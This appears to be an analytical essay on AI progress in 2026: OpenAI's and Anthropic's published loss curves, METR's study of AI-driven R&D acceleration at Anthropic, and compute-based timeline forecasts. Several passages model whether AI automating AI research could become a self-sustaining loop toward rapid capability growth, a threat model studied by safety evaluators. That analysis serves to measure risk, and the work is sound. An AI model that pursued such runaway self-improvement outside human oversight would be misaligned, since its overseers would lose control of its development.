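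The multiples are rough because the calculation applies an exponent from ordinary text to code. It still favours Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI kept one base model for a long time, while its hardware and the field's methods improved, and then made several years of gains within months. AI-written research may have helped, but the size of the fall can be explained without it.

The floor also affects how much a given fall in loss matters. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about a fifth of the remaining loss if the floor is 0.40, and almost 90% if it is 0.68. Pachocki says more generally that near the floor, a smaller fall corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence. A forecaster who treats every fall of 0.07 as equal will therefore misjudge the later ones.

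Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the explanations. If all the models lay close to one smooth curve, compute alone would account for the fall in loss. If the 2026 models had much lower losses than earlier models trained with the same FLOP, OpenAI must have improved its methods or its data. Outsiders would also need the losses on other kinds of text and the share of code in each model's training data to tell better methods from better data.

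### Could the test be misleading?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many different tokens, so it tends to split a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this change.

Suppose the tokenizer used by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 needs 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4's to encode OpenAI's code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91 ÷ 0.95, or 0.96, with the newer tokenizer. GPT-4o, at 0.904, would have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05, rather than the uncorrected 0.006. GPT-4.5's improvement would be about 0.08 instead of 0.034, and would no longer be smaller than the scaling law predicts.

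Failing to correct for the change would therefore make the flat years look flatter than they were and exaggerate METR's ratio of seven. It would not explain the fall in 2026, because OpenAI had switched two years earlier.

According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small. Chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens. If the losses on single tokens typically vary by about 2, the error is about 0.02 for a test of 10,000 tokens and about 0.002 for a test of a million. Some of this error cancels out in comparisons between models because every model is tested on the same text. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, but it could hardly explain a fall of 0.14.

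The models may also have improved more at this kind of text than at others, which is harder to rule out. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, or on code that resembles its own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on essays or scientific papers. Raschka expects some of the gains in pre-training to come from choices about how much code to include. And if OpenAI's own models wrote part of the test code, later models might predict it easily because they write similar code.

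Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible.

The best outside evidence comes from Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. Since a second developer has reached a loss well below GPT-4o's 0.904, OpenAI's lower losses are less likely to come from a fault in its own testing.

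But Microsoft hardly provides an independent check. It had OpenAI's permission to use the test set, which other labs don't have, and a model trained mainly on code would do well on this test whichever company trained it. One result at 0.819 also doesn't show whether 0.76 is accurate.

For comparisons with labs that use other tokenizers, Suleyman suggests bits per byte. This is the total loss over a text, converted to bits by dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, then divided by the number of bytes, which for plain English is the number of characters. The four words of "I really like chocolate" had a total loss of 7.82, or 11.3 bits. Over 23 characters, including spaces, that is 0.49 bits per byte. Splitting "chocolate" into two tokens leaves this figure unchanged. The labs would still have to agree on the test text, and none of them would want to give its private code to a competitor.

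### Claude's curve and its compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which starts with Claude 1 in 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve ends with three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors. It also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's combined measure of ability.

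Readers can't tell from the two curves which lab is ahead. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's point that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the curves' shapes can be compared.

On the same day, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who had led the first scaling-law study with Kaplan, said that people overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that several took far less. One IT之家 report attributes this statement to Kaplan, but 机器之心 and IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* both name McCandlish.

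McCandlish concludes that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that compute is a less accurate guide to the frontier than people had expected. Epoch's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress makes the 10^26 FLOP figure less surprising. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP in August 2026 does as much as 5 × 10^26 FLOP did in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute have 5 × 10^26 FLOP at their upper end. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data.

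"Most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models may well have taken more. Still, the statement weakens any forecast that infers a lab's progress from the size of its runs alone. It also weakens rules with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would miss many of the year's most capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

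Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. IT之家 gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in AECI. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

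These pairs are Kaplan's main evidence against Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a shared limit on development, since such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. They are weaker evidence against a link between pre-training loss and capability, because o1 and o3 went through large-scale RL for reasoning and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss scores 10 points higher.

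Loss seems to track the strength of the base model. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it doesn't measure what RL and longer reasoning add, which for OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 was more than GPT-4.5's larger pre-training run added.

OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with the RL it gave o3, so the most useful comparison is missing. If the two gains simply add up, such a model would have scored about 159 (149 + 10), and OpenAI gave up a better model for speed and lower costs. If a better base also makes RL more effective, as Khatri's result with Llama 4 Scout suggests, the score would have been higher. If RL mostly teaches a model things that a larger base already does well, the score would have been lower than 159.

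Trends over time show the same gap between loss and ability. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch links this to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI led the shift to these methods while its loss was nearly flat, so anyone watching only the loss would have concluded that progress had stopped while it was accelerating.

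Abilities do not appear to have sped up again in 2026, even though the loss began to fall that year. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, separates the trends by lab and finds only one acceleration at each. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and have followed a roughly straight line since then. Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025, for reasons still in dispute.

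If that is right, a sevenfold change in how fast OpenAI's loss falls has had no visible effect on how fast its scores rise. Perhaps the gains from RL shrank as the gains from pre-training returned, so OpenAI needed the better base models just to stay on trend. This would fit Ord's warning about the cost of further RL, and McGrew's prediction that labs would return to pre-training once RL became expensive. Or the index may not measure what the newer models do best, since few benchmarks include open problems in mathematics. There are too few scores to tell which explanation is right, but they are a good reason not to forecast from the sevenfold figure alone that AI will improve seven times faster.

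### Why labs had kept the curves secret

Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish because the figures show competitors more clearly where it stands. 机器之心 describes loss curves as among the most sensitive information a lab has, because they reflect the combined quality of its data, model design and algorithms. A finished product reveals much less, since a competitor can't easily tell whether a good model comes from a strong base model or from clever RL.

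Competitors can learn from a published loss curve that an improvement is possible, even if they can't learn how to reproduce it. A lab that had concluded from GPT-4.5 that pre-training was nearly exhausted could see from OpenAI's chart that the loss had since fallen by another 0.1 or more. It might then move researchers and chips back to pre-training. Competitors would have found it just as useful to know at the time about the years when OpenAI's loss was flat, because they would have learned that its lead depended on RL and that a lab with a better base model had a chance to overtake it.

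Labs keep their training compute secret for similar reasons. McCandlish acknowledges that disclosing even a rough upper limit on its compute puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. A competitor that knows both a model's abilities and its training FLOP can work out how efficient the lab's methods are and decide whether to spend its next dollar on chips or on research.

Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the figures can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. That underestimates what OpenAI had to gain, since it wanted other labs to adopt the measure and its newest figures were flattering. Disclosure would do more harm to a lab whose loss had stopped falling, especially one trying to raise money for a larger run.

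Anthropic also had a legal reason for caution. thezvi pointed out that the quiet period after its share listing ran until 14 December, and that investors might ask why a figure important enough to publish had not been in the prospectus. He expected Anthropic to wait until the period ended, but Kaplan published ten days earlier.

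## METR's study of why Anthropic's progress sped up

In late 2025, Anthropic's models began to improve faster on the company's own index of ability. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates models for the labs, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying the size and cause of the change. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts progress at about twice the earlier rate and tentatively attributes most of the increase to AI. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the report before publication.

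The cause of a speedup matters as much for timelines as its size. A lab that speeds up by adding chips at a faster rate slows down again once it can't keep up that rate, whereas a lab that speeds up because its models help with research may get its next model sooner, and that model may help even more.

### What METR could see

The team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

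thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a summary of the data. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and RL, and its training compute in many domains. It also shared headcounts, code volumes, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met the team often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR was therefore well informed, but it depended on the company it was assessing. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes.

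METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. Both did so. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a post on X, which ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

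thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

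### How much faster

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
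| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of its former progress in one year. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card (the document on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released.

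The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

A hypothetical example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a lab's benchmark score rises from 50% to 60% in one year and from 90% to 95% in a later one. To compare the gains in ability, we have to know how much harder the last few questions are. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, the later gain is 1.4 times the earlier one. If it follows a logistic distribution, which has more very hard questions, the later gain is 1.8 times the earlier one. The estimate depends more on this choice as models approach full marks on the available benchmarks.

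Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so some of the later growth would only be a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparisons with those developers' models would understate Claude's abilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these caveats.

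METR also warns that its baseline, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has at times understated gains in real-world impact. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks with answers that a program or person can readily grade, which excludes a lab's harder decisions, such as which experiment is worth running.

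### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. In August 2026, it said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

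METR reviewed both versions and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but the public wording placed Anthropic below the threshold, while the private wording left open whether Anthropic had crossed it.

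METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. It adds that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

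### What one model can prove

Before METR's assessment, the public had seen one striking sign of acceleration when Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models in early 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke or one lab catching up. Anthropic could have done a larger training run, or improved the model's agentic skills, meaning its ability to carry out long tasks with tools. Or AI could have sped up the research behind the model.

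A single model isn't enough evidence to distinguish a lasting speedup in research from a one-time gain due to a large training run. Suppose a lab normally gains 10 index points a year, and one unusually large run adds another 10 at once. Its progress doubles that year, but if the next models again gain 10 points a year, its research is no faster than before.

Figures on how much code Anthropic's staff write with Mythos can show that the model is useful for research, but they can't show that AI-assisted research produced it either. A more capable model raises these figures regardless of why it is more capable.

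Later models are better evidence because the explanations make different predictions about them. If a single large pre-training run caused the speedup, the trend should return to its old slope from a higher starting point. If Anthropic was catching up, it should slow down once it reaches its competitors. If AI is speeding up research, the trend should stay steep, and other labs with equally good models should speed up too.

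METR had three unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi writes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Mythos was a single step on an unchanged trend, but he thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Brinsa reports that METR also found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump because of the unreleased models.

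This is progress on the question, but three models finished within about four months are limited evidence. They may also share a base model, as several of OpenAI's did, and a lab can take longer than four months to catch up.

### Why training compute is not the explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it did not publish the figures behind this conclusion. Anthropic had shared its training compute by domain, so METR could directly compare growth before and after October 2025, whereas outsiders have to guess the size of each run.

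A rough calculation suggests that if faster growth in training compute had caused the speed-up, it would have been conspicuous. Epoch's growth rates for algorithms (3 times a year) and compute (about 4.5 times) together multiply effective compute by about 13.5 a year. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its yearly gain would require effective compute to grow by 13.5 × 13.5, or about 182 times, a year. If algorithms still improved only threefold, training compute would have to grow about 60-fold a year, while Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing about fourfold.

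The same calculation makes the result surprising. With compute still growing 4.5 times a year, the yearly gain from better algorithms would have to be 40-fold instead of threefold, which is more than three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR argues more generally that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling compute, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal.

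Steady growth in training compute still contributes to progress. METR rules out only that this growth sped up. Mythos could still have had a larger training run, because the compute used for individual models rises in jumps even when the overall trend is smooth.

A lab can also make more progress with the same total compute by moving some of it to a stage where it helps more. popst, a user of the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that labs' progress may be temporarily faster because they are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. RL is one such method, as the calculation for GPT-5 showed. If RL explains part of the increase at Anthropic, that part will fade as RL becomes a large share of training costs.

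### How much of it is AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on AI's share, and that one researcher said hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up.

The early part of the acceleration is hard to credit to AI because of when it happened. popst doubts that AI sped up any lab researcher before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out in the autumn of 2025. Progress on the Epoch index had sped up at least 18 months before that, so the pace of progress can nearly double without AI doing the research.

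Anthropic's acceleration started in October 2025, almost as soon as those coding models became available. Research takes months to turn into a finished model, so AI assistance is very unlikely to have started the acceleration. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

If other causes produced most of the acceleration at first and AI produces 80% of it now, then either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or total progress should have kept speeding up during the year. METR sees signs that some growth rates rose further, but a fit with one average rate for the whole period since October 2025 can't show which happened.

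Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people with research and seldom does it alone. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more ideas. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers reported "signs of life", which suggest that such contributions could come soon.

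Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work. If Claude did that 26% without any human help, the same staff could get about 1.35 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.74). So if AI has caused most of a doubling in the speed of progress, much of its contribution must come from helping with work that people lead, as the interviews suggest.

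### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The reported figure for Mythos Preview was four times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold productivity gain would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considers a gain this large very unlikely.

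A twelvefold speedup, by the same definition, is even harder to believe. Even if AI did some tasks instantly, everything else would have to fit into a twelfth of the old working time, or five minutes of each hour. Reading results, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try next surely took more than that.

People change what they work on when part of it takes less time, so how they used to divide their time is an imperfect guide. A researcher who runs ten experiments in the time one used to take has, in a sense, done ten times as much. But the nine extra experiments are mostly ones that had not seemed worth a day's work, so they are probably worth less on average. A shortage of chips may also delay them.

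Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain does not equal a gain for the company. METR had already criticised a more formal survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In its May review of the report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing that people are poorly calibrated when answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

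If staff exaggerate about equally each time, the increase from four to twelve may still be evidence that newer models help more, but it doesn't show how much.

### Tadepalli's objection

METR's 80% also depends on what else changed, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that Anthropic's research compute grew along with its use of AI. Research compute includes the chips for experiments, so more of it can speed up research even if the training runs for finished models grow no faster than before. METR lists experiment compute and training compute as separate bottlenecks, so easing one does not necessarily ease the other.

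In Tadepalli's model, the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Doubling both doubles progress (1.46 × 1.37 = 2).

Suppose progress doubled because labour and compute both doubled, and AI supplied all the extra labour. Without the extra compute, AI would have raised progress by 46%, which is 46% of the total increase. If we count compute first, it accounts for 37% of the increase and AI for the other 63%. On a logarithmic scale, where the order doesn't matter, AI's share is 55%. All three shares are well below 80%. AI's share falls further if hiring supplied some of the extra labour. With 30% more staff, AI has to multiply labour by only 1.54 to complete the doubling, and its share on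 the logarithmic scale drops to about 34%.

The model also shows what the productivity claims would imply if research compute stayed the same:

| Labour multiplied by | Progress multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 |
| 3.5 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 2.14 |
| 12 | 3.92 |

A true twelvefold gain would have nearly quadrupled progress, which is above the top of METR's range. By METR's own figures, AI would have to multiply research labour by only about 2.5 to account for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, with shares measured on a logarithmic scale.

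The objection is sound in principle, but the formula can explain too much if we apply it to all growth in research compute. By the split of Anthropic's accounts given earlier, its spending on training, research and internal use rose about 4.9-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. By the formula, that increase would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.04, leaving none of the speedup to attribute to AI. Yet Anthropic's compute had been growing about fourfold a year for some time. By the same formula, progress should have sped up by a factor of almost 1.9 every year, but it showed no such acceleration between March 2024 and October 2025.

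Something must have offset the extra compute. Most likely, new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If so, an input growing at its old rate only keeps progress steady, and it must grow faster than before to explain an acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's research compute used to grow fourfold a year and then grew 4.9-fold. The new growth factor is about 1.2 times the old one, which would make progress about 10% faster and explain roughly a seventh of the acceleration, leaving enough unexplained to be consistent with METR's 80%.

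This estimate is limited by the accounts it relies on. They measure dollars rather than chips, they give no split for the years before 2025, and their "internal use" figure includes staff using Claude, which belongs under labour in the model. METR saw better data, but until Anthropic publishes some of it, Tadepalli's objection is a good reason to treat 80% as near the upper end of what the public evidence supports.

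OpenAI gives AI less credit for its own gains in 2026, since Pachocki ranks automation behind long-term investments in research and compute. This is compatible with METR's account, because he was explaining OpenAI's base models, while METR was explaining why Anthropic's finished models began to improve faster. AI may help more with RL, which has many checkable tasks, than with pre-training. Still, OpenAI also uses advanced models in its research, and its benchmark scores have improved at roughly the same rate since 2024. If AI assistance alone were enough to double a lab's rate of progress, OpenAI's scores should have started rising faster too.

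### Would the loop sustain itself?

AI could double the speed of research once and then add little more. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough that the next improvement comes sooner.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wildly different expert views on how much AI will speed up its own development. Some researchers expect AI systems to find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, until several years of progress happen in one. Others expect AI to speed up progress but doubt that the feedback loop will run away, because new algorithms may become too hard to find or software progress may depend on compute, which takes longer to expand. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

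Tadepalli's exponents make it possible to work through a simple case. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research labour that a lab gets from its chips. If research compute also doubles, research goes twice as fast. If it stays the same, research goes only 1.46 times as fast. Meanwhile, each doubling takes more research than the last, because the easy ideas have gone. Dividing the extra research by the extra speed gives the time for the next doubling:

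| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed if research compute also doubles | Time needed if research compute stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 1.7 times | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 2.2 times | 1.10 | 1.50 |

Progress accelerates when the value is below 1, because each doubling comes sooner than the last, and slows when it is above 1. In the middle row, the same AI systems produce accelerating progress in a lab that can double its research compute with each step and slowing progress in one that can't.

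People still lead most of the research at today's labs, so doubling a model's efficiency raises total research labour by much less than a factor of two, and the loop is weaker than in the table. It would get stronger as AI took over more of the work.

A doubled rate of progress is compatible with every row. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. To choose between the rows, outsiders would need to know how much research each past efficiency gain took. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, but the estimates based on them are among the material Anthropic removed.

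## Forecasts that turn compute into dates

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster has to know how far away it is and how fast labs are approaching it. Since 2020, forecasters have measured that distance first in training compute, then in the length of the tasks models can complete, and lately in how much AI speeds up AI research. Their predicted dates have shifted by decades, and much of the shift came from their choice of measure.

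### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report estimating when a lab could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used reference points from biology.

Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. A person lives through about a billion seconds by age 32, so growing up takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. At the other extreme, she put the computation done by all nervous systems over evolution at about 10^41 FLOP. She gave 65% of the weight to three anchors in between. These assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain, trained on as much data as scaling laws suggest. They differed in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance,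 because with slower feedback each training example takes more compute.

Together the anchors gave a probability distribution over the compute needed with 2020's algorithms. Cotra then projected how much a lab could bring to bear in each later year:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithms since 2020

Her central assumptions were that the largest run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would double roughly every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and would buy twice as much roughly every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.

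The compute estimate for 2025 is 10^9 dollars × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar × 4, or 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The total then grows about 2.5-fold a year. If transformative AI needs 10^33 FLOP, the total reaches that level around 2040, and if it needs 10^36, around 2050. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution of compute requirements that lies below the compute available by then. Cotra's median was about 2050.

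Two years later she moved it to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that this might need only training with fast feedback, which takes less compute. Progress had also been faster than she expected.

The best-known objection came in 2021 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much a computer would need, and that new methods would change that amount anyway. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. A second weakness is that the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the median depends mostly on Cotra's judgement of how much weight each deserves.

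Her forecast of raw compute has held up well. The formula implies a training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and outside estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. But she seems to have greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two and a half years, a gain of only 1.3 times a year, while Epoch estimates a gain of about 3 times a year.

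### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch's figure comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared the losses of language models built since 2012 to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same loss. The figure covers only pre-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, but with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. That estimate is based on METR's time horizons, which also reflect post-training.

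Epoch's researchers later estimated about 6 from the combined benchmark scores behind the ECI. In late 2025, Aaron Scher estimated between 16 and 60 by looking at how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it.

These estimates differ largely because they count different things as algorithmic progress. Suppose a leading lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a follower matches its scores with 5 × 10^24, a twentyfold reduction. Part of that reduction may come from distilling the leader's model or copying RL tasks that the leader developed. The leader could not have used either shortcut, since there was nothing to copy yet. So 20 is a fair measure of the drop in compute needed to reproduce last year's abilities, but it probably exaggerates how much faster the frontier can move.

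Small experiments don't settle the matter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, volunteers had cut the training time 33-fold since May 2024, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Over about two years, that is a 5- to 6-fold speedup per year. But the contestants tune one tiny model for one target, and some of their tricks may not work on larger models.

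The table shows how the assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects forecasts made with Cotra's method. Her assumptions on spending and hardware stay the same.

| Compute needed with 2020 algorithms | 1.3 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2032 | 2026 | before 2025 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 2040 | 2030 | 2027 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2050 | 2034 | 2030 |
| 10^41 FLOP | 2070 | 2041 | 2035 |

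At 60 times a year, a 2025 run would have been equivalent to more than 10^35 FLOP. Transformative AI did not arrive that year, so anyone who accepts that rate for the whole period must also reject most of Cotra's anchors as too low. The gains and the requirement have to be measured in the same way, and there is no way to check this using biology.

### Extending METR's time horizons

Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons avoid the question of how much compute a mind needs. METR gives a model a set of software tasks that people have also done, and records how often it succeeds at each. Then it fits a curve of this form:

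success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated an H of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. If H is 16 hours, k is about 1, and the model should succeed on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

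METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024, they have doubled closer to every four months. Multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings needed to reach a target horizon gives a forecast. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. Starting from April 2026, that would take about 14 months at the faster rate, until May 2027, and about 24 months at the slower rate, until March 2028.

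The method is easy to use, but its starting point is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. That is more than the progress needed to go from 16 hours to a working month.

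The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest in the suite. Long tasks are also expensive to time. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If those estimates are double the true times, the longest horizons could be nearly double what they should be.

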